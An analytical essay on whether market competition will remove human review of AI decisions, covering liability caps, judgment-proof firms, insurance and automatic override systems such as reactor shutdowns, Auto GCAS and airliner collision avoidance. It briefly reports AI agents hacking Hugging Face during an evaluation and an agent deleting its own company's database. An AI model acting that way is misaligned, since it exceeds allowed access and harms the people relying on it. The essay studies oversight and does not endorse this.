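Much of the evidence for rapid AI adoption is about people using AI for advice. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A San Francisco Bay Area doctor who co-wrote the reply reports that he and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to flag any problems. In that case the AI is checking the doctor's plan, so human review is still in place.

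In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions, and that the American Medical Association counted transcribing dictated notes when it found that a majority of doctors use AI. In 2024, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing decisions over to AI. The adoption figures are now old, and Utah's prescription pilot goes beyond second opinions. Still, the figures alone don't show that professionals have stopped making the decisions themselves.

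Advice becomes unreviewed delegation when the person passes it on unread. The AI Futures Project mentions lawyers who cited nonexistent cases, which they could have checked, and then had to admit that their AI had made them up. One lawyer in a hurry can cause this without any decision by the firm. An employee who skips the reading saves an evening and risks mostly the client's case and the firm's reputation. The observation that people often use AI against company policy is therefore more troubling than the adoption figures, because an organisation can have a sensible rule about review that its employees don't follow.

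Liability may not prevent this either. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recounts a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law. She asks whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop, and the one who gets sued if the AI is wrong, when the AI has been right the last twenty times and the doctor has learned to trust it. A hospital might want the doctor's signature mainly so that any lawsuit targets the doctor. Competition would then remove the time for review even though a doctor still signs off.

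### Whether careless rivals survive

A firm that decides faster gains little if its mistakes ruin it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the self-driving car industry shows this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe Waymo as both the most cautious company and the leader on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. But they compare only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive and had not yet clearly suffered for it.

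Market discipline can work on companies whose errors are frequent and visible, but it is much less effective when a company's first serious error is years away. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 very large loans a year without review, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake that bankrupts the lender. It has about a 61% chance of surviving five years. A competitor whose reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes has about a 90% chance, but it has to pay the reviewers every year. If that expense drives it out of business within three years, its lower risk of a ruinous mistake won't have saved it. Meanwhile, about six out of ten careless lenders would still be trading after five years, with clean records and lower prices.

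Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unregulated competition can remove safeguards. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and their American examples include garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Such a race ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. This brings them closer to their opponents, because both sides need to know whether regulation will arrive in time.

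Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that decades of accumulated veto points had hobbled American government. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They also pointed out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Defenders who face automated attacks may then have to drop review to keep up, whatever their market rivals do.

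### Labs, governments and armed forces

Ordinary market discipline is weakest among the three adopters that the AI Futures Project considers most important. AI labs face little regulation and are good at using their own models. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which also suggests that a leading lab can neglect precautions it knows about. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that even self-improving AI would face obstacles outside the technology, though they acknowledge that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

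On governments, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also raises the suspicion that a chatbot supplied the formula for President Trump's 2025 tariffs, which the government denies. Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, it was giving advice that officials could have rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into careless adoption, because the resulting accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which provoked a backlash in many countries and never set off an arms race.

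Nuclear weapons did set off an arms race, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that an army without AI would be outmatched and that governments will be forced to rely on automated defences. There is also little evidence for that claim. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but concedes that it does not know the details of how the military uses AI. The contracts don't show whether anyone still reviews a decision to fire.

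The two camps disagree less about the near future. In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, about the period before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, they all expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable enough, so even these three did not expect competition to remove review everywhere at once. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making, but this is a recommendation, and competition may lead organisations to ignore it.

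The two camps disagree about how long that period will last. In the Asterisk statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

### Four questions that divide the two views

Both sides doubt that a person can keep approving every AI decision in a competitive market. They disagree about what happens to decisions where a mistake would be ruinous, and the answer depends mostly on four questions.

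An organisation that bears the full loss from its own mistakes has a strong reason to keep checking high-stakes decisions, so the market discipline Narayanan and Kapoor describe can work. But if most of the loss falls on customers, bystanders or taxpayers, a decision with enormous consequences for them may matter little to the organisation making it.

Researchers disagree about whether people can act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few tasks need superhuman speed, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect commerce to move too fast for people to understand. Whether a rule can give people more time depends on what causes the hurry. A regulator can slow a whole market by imposing the same waiting period on everyone, but no rule will give a pilot more time before a collision.

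Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards and elected bodies could survive in form while struggling to exercise real control. A human signature on every large decision therefore wouldn't be enough to refute the argument that competition removes review. Settling the dispute requires evidence of how long reviewers spend on each decision, what they can see and how often they change the outcome.

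Single decisions may be the wrong thing to measure, because an agent that makes ten thousand small purchases may never reach the review threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control through choices that each look sensible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking both the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised. A company could score close to zero on the first measure and very high on the second.

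## Who pays when an unreviewed decision goes wrong

A firm deciding whether to pay for a reviewer has little reason to count the part of a loss that falls on customers, bystanders or taxpayers (an externalized cost).

### A share of the loss and a cap on it

Suppose a firm bears a share s of any loss, L, and nothing can make it pay more than a fixed sum, A. That sum is its liability cap, which may come from a law, a contract or simply a lack of money. An error then costs the firm the smaller of sL and A. If the reviewer adds no errors, review is worth its cost to the firm only when

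kp × min(sL, A) > c.

Suppose a decision has $1 million at stake, the machine making it errs once in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer who costs $5 catches 80% of errors. Review prevents $80 of expected loss, so a firm that bore the whole loss would pay for it. If the firm's liability is capped at $50,000, review saves it only $4, less than the reviewer costs. The firm therefore drops the review, which saves it $1 and adds $76 to everyone else's expected loss.

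A firm that bears 5% of every loss also saves only $4 on that decision, but the two firms behave very differently as the stakes rise.

| Loss if the decision is wrong | Expected loss that a $5 review prevents | Saving to a firm that bears 5% | Saving to a firm with a $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $4 | $0.20 | $4 |
| $1 million | $80 | $4 | $4 |
| $10 million | $800 | $40 | $4 |
| $100 million | $8,000 | $400 | $4 |

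If the firm bears only 5% of the loss, its threshold for review rises from $62,500 to $1.25 million, and it still pays for a reviewer above that. The firm with the cap never pays for one, however high the stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation about consequential decisions therefore holds in a weaker form in the first case and fails in the second.

The problem gets worse as machines become more reliable. If the machine erred once in 1,000 decisions, review would save the firm with the cap up to $40 per decision, and the firm would keep it for large decisions. If the machine became ten times as reliable, review would save the firm at most $4, less than it costs, so the firm would drop it at every level of stakes, even though it would still be worth having for any decision above $62,500. A cap can therefore do no harm for years and then lead the firm to drop review when the technology improves.

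Deciders sometimes suffer directly from their own errors, without a court making them liable. A pilot can die in the same crash as the passengers, and a company whose agent deletes its own database has nobody to pass the loss to. But an error can also profit the decider, as when a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment.

### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a person or firm could cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawyers call such a party judgment proof. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either way they lose everything they have.

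Shavell finds two effects: firms take too little care, which here means too little review, and they take on activities they should have left alone. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, only because it could never pay for all of that damage. An AI company needs much less capital than a utility. A dozen people with a small bank balance could run an agent that handles other people's money or medicines, and a large firm can put a risky business into a subsidiary that owns very little.

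The firm's incentive to be careful also depends on the kind of liability it faces. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking proper care frees it from liability.

Suppose the firm in the example has $60,000, and courts accept review as proper care. Under strict liability, the reviewer saves it $4.80, since one error in five still gets through and the firm pays for it. Under negligence, the reviewer saves it the entire expected payment of $6, so it keeps the reviewer. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only for firms with between $50,000 and $62,500. The improvement also depends on what courts accept as proper review, because if a signature is enough, the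 firm will pay only for a signature.

Poor firms have little reason to buy insurance, so they may have no insurer to insist on review. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. In Shavell's model, a party that cares only about its average gains and losses never buys cover for more than it owns, and even a cautious one buys none if its assets are low enough.

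### A cap set by law

The United States limits what nuclear companies can owe for an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could bankrupt them. Today, the operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large American reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides what further help to give the victims. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

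Liability alone gives an American nuclear operator little more reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $20 billion one. Operators still staff their control rooms, partly because a company that wrecks its reactor loses an asset worth billions, whatever it owes others. The pooled layer also gives each company an interest in how carefully the others run their plants. Probably more important, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants and the people who operate them, and sets minimum numbers of licensed staff. A company couldn't remove those staff to save money even if it judged the savings worth the risk.

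The nuclear case therefore shows that a liability cap need not end human control if a regulator requires that control. Most businesses that use AI have contracts that limit their liability but no regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### A cap set by contract

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. The Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said its liability should be less than $10 million. The two companies' contract limits CrowdStrike's total liability and excludes consequential losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

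The dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike is about a software update rather than AI, but it also involves a check that was allegedly skipped. Delta claims that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer, and Gizmodo reported that the judge quoted this allegation in letting the case continue. Such a test is not strictly human review, but the incentive to run it is similar. If the test costs $1,000 and never misses a fault, it is worth running to prevent a $500 million loss when more than one update in 500,000 is faulty, but to avoid a $10 million liability only when more than one in 10,000 is. CrowdStrike has many customers whose claims add up, so its actual incentive was stronger than the Delta contract alone would create.

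In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia dismissed part of Delta's suit but let much of it proceed. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta may try to prove gross negligence. This claim is the main threat to the cap, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* includes CrowdStrike's view that the judge acknowledged the cap and let the claim through only under the lenient standards of an early stage. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike told investors that the two sides were still gathering evidence, and whether the cap will hold remains undecided.

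Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike and have recovered nothing from it in court. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit in June 2025 because, according to CrowdStrike's (2025) announcement of the decision, the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*). Delta's customers may do better against Delta itself, as a judge has reportedly revived some of their claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

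Insurers bore other losses. United Airlines is suing one of its insurers, Homesite, over an unpaid $5 million share of its outage claim, and says that every other insurer paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

CrowdStrike also bore some of the cost. Its *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists expenses from the outage, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next. Another $18.1 million followed in the quarter to April 2026, bringing the total to about $196 million. That is less than two fifths of what Delta alone says it lost, but about twenty times the $10 million that CrowdStrike's lawyer gave as an upper limit for Delta's claim. By contrast, the company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects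 insurance to cover them in full.

These figures give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. A contract can limit the damages a company owes, but the company must still pay the lawyers' fees and other costs that follow a notorious failure. In this case, though, everyone soon knew whose update had caused the crash.

### Harm that is hard to trace

A firm can also avoid paying because nobody connects the harm to it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for separating this "disappearing defendant" problem from the "judgment proof" problem, where the firm lacks the assets to pay. They complain that economists had used the two terms interchangeably.

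In the model, higher damages can correct for poor tracing only when the firm has the money to pay them. If victims manage to trace only one harm in twenty, the firm expects to pay 5% of the losses it causes, which lowers s. Courts could make up for this by awarding twenty times the loss in the cases that reach them. For a $1 million loss, the firm would owe $20 million in one case out of twenty, so its expected payment would again be $1 million. But if the firm owns only $50,000, it pays $50,000 however large the award.

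Errors by AI systems will often be hard to trace. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant may never learn that the decision was an error, or that software made it. If the software makes errors on 1% of applicants, each rejection looks ordinary, and only someone with access to thousands of files could find the pattern. Even then, the bank might blame the developer, the developer might blame the bank's data, and the applicant would have to work out which to sue.

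### The reply that regulation can make firms pay

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay says past races to the bottom happened because customers and workers struggled to judge safety. Buyers could not tell from a tin of meat how clean the factory was, so a clean factory earned no more for its tins than a dirty one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the race goes away" once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of their safety practices.

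Companies can face regulation as well as lawsuits. Regulators can set standards for how a company works and inspect it, hold it liable for the results, or require labels and certificates so that buyers can judge for themselves. Inspections work even if the company has no money to pay damages, so a low liability cap leaves this check in place. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards and can penalise companies that fall short. For self-driving cars, the authorities mostly gathered evidence and set standards, but they could also take away a company's permit, as they did with Cruise.

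Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, market forces did not align the companies' revenue with the public's interest, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media's harms are difficult to trace, that a crash damages a carmaker's reputation at once, and that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards.

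That long history is less reassuring than it sounds. They note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety to be the manufacturer's responsibility. Crashes were just as visible then, so being able to trace harm was evidently not enough to make manufacturers pay. The rules that did so came much later. Regulation also followed disaster in several of their other examples. New York rewrote its factory laws after a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory killed 146 people in 1911. A race that eventually ends can still go on for decades, and reform comes too late for the people who die before then.

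Their argument is therefore strongest as a prediction about where human review will last. Review should last longest where harm is visible, the responsible firm can afford to pay, and a regulator already has the power to stop it. A bank's payment system comes closer to meeting these conditions than a recruiter's screening software.

### Whether firms pay for AI errors today

Existing law applies to many AI errors, since a company cannot escape an ordinary negligence claim by showing that software made the decision. Legal changes specific to AI are more mixed.

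The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Losing cover gives a company with $1 billion in assets more reason to check what its systems do, because it now bears its own losses. A company with $50,000 can still lose at most $50,000, and the people it harms lose the insurer that might have paid them.

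The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address harm that is hard to trace. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. Without these powers in place, victims often have to work out for themselves how a system they have never seen works.

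European victims have another way to seek compensation under a revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. The directive covers software and does not require proof of fault. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so a patient injured by a faulty medical system could use it. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as that of the wrongly rejected borrower.

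American lawmakers have mostly proposed liability rules rather than passed them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

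The states have not clearly gone further. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included liability for AI developers. The three most significant state bills that followed departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability, and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Developer liability would help with the judgment-proof problem, since a leading AI company can pay far more than most of its customers. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties who have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. AI developers have only some of that control. A developer can lower a model's error rate, but the customer decides whether anyone reviews the model's decisions. A liable developer might require review in its terms of use, or refuse to let its model make some kinds of payment unattended. It might also just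 raise its prices, leaving the customer's incentives unchanged. A business customer that loses its own money, as Delta did, would presumably not count as a third party, so it would still depend on its contract.

So far, the reply describes what governments could do more than what they have done. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves called in 2026 for lawmakers to make AI companies clearly liable for their agents, which suggests that they see the same gap.

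### Losses too large for anyone to pay

Even perfect liability law cannot make a company pay more than it is worth. Suppose a decision by an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company that runs the system is worth $100 billion. A thorough review that catches 80% of such errors would cost $1 million and prevent $8 million of expected loss. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the review saves it only $80,000, far less than the review costs. A court could raise the award to $100 trillion without changing that figure, because bankruptcy is already the largest financial penalty the company can face.

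Compulsory insurance is attractive because it turns a remote loss that the company would ignore into a bill it has to pay. The company could never pay $10 trillion afterwards, but it could pay a $10 million premium beforehand, which is the expected loss from one unreviewed decision. If spending $1 million on review cut the premium to $2 million, the company would save $8 million on the premium.

When insurance is compulsory, a firm's incentive to keep a reviewer depends on whether the insurer can verify the review. In the earlier example of a $1 million decision and a firm with $50,000, suppose that a cheaper reviewer costs $3. Without insurance, the firm would keep this reviewer because the review saves it $4. If the law makes the firm buy full cover, an insurer that can verify the review charges $100 without it and $20 with it, so the firm still keeps the reviewer. An insurer that can't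 verify it charges the same either way, so the firm saves nothing by reviewing and stops. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes more generally that a mandate improves care when insurers can observe that care and weakens it when they cannot. An insurer can easily confirm that a bank employs ten reviewers, but it is much harder to confirm that they read what they approve.

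Insurance also doesn't solve the original problem for the largest losses, because no insurer could pay out $10 trillion either. A government could take on the risk and charge for it, but it would need to know how likely a failure is. It takes about three million error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, and nobody can run trials in which an error would be catastrophic.

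A regulator could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (1986) objects that this shuts out some firms that ought to operate. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay for that expected loss without having millions in assets. Criminal penalties don't depend on a company's assets, since a manager may fear prison even when the company has none left to lose, but they are costly to impose and come after the harm.

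Prior approval does not depend on what anyone can pay. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires a physician to check the first 250 patients' renewals, and that requirement would still apply if the company were nearly bankrupt. Shavell warns that such rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that they don't stop a firm that follows them from doing too much of a risky activity. It also matters what is being approved. Several of the American proposals would let the government block a dangerous model before its release, but a customer could still connect an approved model to a bank account and have nobody check the payments.

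## Automatic systems that act because people are too slow

An emergency in a nuclear plant, a cockpit or a car can leave a person a few seconds or less to act. A reviewer who decides too late to prevent an accident is of no use, even to an operator who bears the full consequences of every error. Engineers have therefore given some automatic systems override authority, the power to act against a person's command or without one. Lives depend on these systems, and most of the designs are older than modern AI.

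### When waiting causes the accident

In a competitive market, a slow firm loses customers to faster ones, whereas in an emergency, delay lets the accident happen.

Suppose a machine detects an apparent emergency and is ready to act. The emergency is real with probability r. If it is real and nobody acts in time, the loss is M, for a missed emergency. If it is not real, acting does harm F, for a false alarm. As long as its action works, a machine that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − r)F. Now make it wait for a reviewer who costs c and never misjudges a case, but who decides too late with probability w. This reviewer stops every false alarm and lets a share w of real emergencies become accidents, so the expected cost is c + rwM. Review pays only when

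(1 − r)F − rwM > c.

A larger loss from one kind of error, F, strengthens the case for review, while a larger loss from the other, M, weakens it. If rwM exceeds (1 − r)F, review does more harm than good, and multiplying all the losses by a thousand only increases the net harm.

Suppose a car can brake by itself, and 90% of the emergencies it detects are real. A crash costs $50,000, a needless stop costs $1,000 on average, and a driver asked for permission to brake would answer too late four times out of five. For each detected emergency, asking would prevent $100 of expected harm from needless stops but cause $36,000 of expected harm from crashes. Asking would be worthwhile only if a needless stop did more than seven times as much damage as a crash.

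Irreversibility is usually a reason to wait, as Arrow and Fisher showed for clearing wild land. With automatic braking and reactor shutdown, it is a reason to act, because nobody can undo a crash or a meltdown. A car that stops unnecessarily can drive on, and a reactor that shuts down unnecessarily can restart.

### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor's protection system continuously compares measurements such as power, coolant temperature and pressure with fixed limits. Many plants have four independent channels of sensors and shut down when readings in any two channels cross a limit, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, breakers then open and cut the current that holds the control rods above the core. The rods fall under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power cut has the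 same effect.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires these systems to start automatically and to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state. Its rules also incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a shutdown to run to completion once it begins. Operators can start a shutdown by hand but are not supposed to be able to stop one midway.

Shutting down a reactor automatically makes sense because a needless shutdown costs far less than a major accident. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of output in a day, whereas the Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion. A day's shutdown would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50,000 would otherwise have led to an accident of that size.

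People still matter as a backup. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. People also have to manage what follows, since a reactor's fuel gives off heat long after the chain reaction stops. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds and the emergency pumps started by themselves. The operators then misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. President Carter's commission of inquiry blamed the operators, but also poor training, confusing procedures and the regulator.

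A shutdown is also safe only if engineers design it to be. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had disabled several protections during a test. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite sections attached to the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group at first blamed mainly the operators, but in 1992 it put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

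### Pulling up a fighter jet

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a tight turn can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force first fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the alarms, and conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off because they came too early.

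In September 2014, the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which can take control of the aircraft. The pilot loads a digital map of the terrain before take-off. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, builds a profile of the highest points ahead, and continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately. If that path touches the profile, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

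The choice of trigger explains much of its success. In trials, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, too little for a pilot to recover unaided. A pilot who could pull up would almost certainly have done so by then, so inaction is strong evidence that the emergency is real. This brings r close to 1 and makes false alarms rare.

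When a ground collision avoidance system activates and the pilot didn't need it, engineers call the activation a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives one condition for avoiding nuisances, which is that at least one control must reach its maximum allowed setting before the aircraft is closest to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early.

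Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a dive and was less than four seconds from death. An automatic system, developed by Lockheed Martin with the Air Force and NASA, rolled his F-16 upright and put it into a climb. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts assume that the pilots would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to doubt when a pilot was unconscious.

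The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel is spending tens of millions of dollars to put it on its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

Pilots can disable Auto GCAS, and a conscious pilot can pull up harder than the software does. But the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual's instruction that the pilot should try "to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch. Under the review threshold, the pilot's intervention isn't justified however high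 the stakes are, because the pilot would spoil more launches than they saved.

### Braking a car

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to ordinary drivers. The US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires new cars to warn the driver and then brake by themselves for a vehicle ahead at speeds between about 6 and 90 miles per hour, and for a pedestrian at up to about 45. In tests that include a braking driver, the driver presses the pedal one second after the warning, during which a car going 62 miles per hour travels 91 feet.

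The rule also bars carmakers from providing an off switch, except in police vehicles, although the system may turn off in a few driving modes, such as towing. It must come back on each time the driver starts the car. To limit needless braking, the rule includes tests such as driving over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to what the driver's own braking would produce.

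None of this binds carmakers yet, and most have until September 2029 to comply. After carmakers and others petitioned against the rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, made only minor changes (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). But on November 24, 2026, it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 because, it said, current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency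 Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026).

Twenty carmakers promised in 2016, before the law required it, to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their cars, vans and pickups. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, negotiated the promise with NHTSA. The promise required much less than the federal rule does. A system could meet it by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two low-speed tests. Carmakers were willing to let the car brake for the driver long before it could avoid every collision, because slowing down a little helps even when it doesn't prevent a crash.

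### Why pilots obey the machine over the controller

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If two aircraft come within roughly 15 to 35 seconds of a possible collision, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. In most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but on some newer Airbus models the autopilot can do it.

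On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system signaled its crew to climb, while the Boeing's signaled its crew to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended, and they collided a little more than half a minute later. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren.

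Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev crew had descended against the collision avoidance system's instruction. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on the system, and the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating only one controller at work during the night. In a similar case earlier, in January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the system's and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

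The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots follow their collision-avoidance system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. One reason is that a controller may need several seconds to notice the conflict, speak and hear a reply. The Zurich controller also could not see what the two systems had advised.

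The other reason is that the two aircraft must coordinate their manoeuvres. Suppose two aircraft at the same height each change altitude by 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds. If one climbs and the other descends, they end up 1,500 feet apart. If both descend, they are still at the same height. A pilot who overrides the system therefore also defeats the other pilot's manoeuvre, even if the choice looks sensible from one cockpit. Regulators responded to the many deaths at Überlingen by giving human instructions less authority.

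### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

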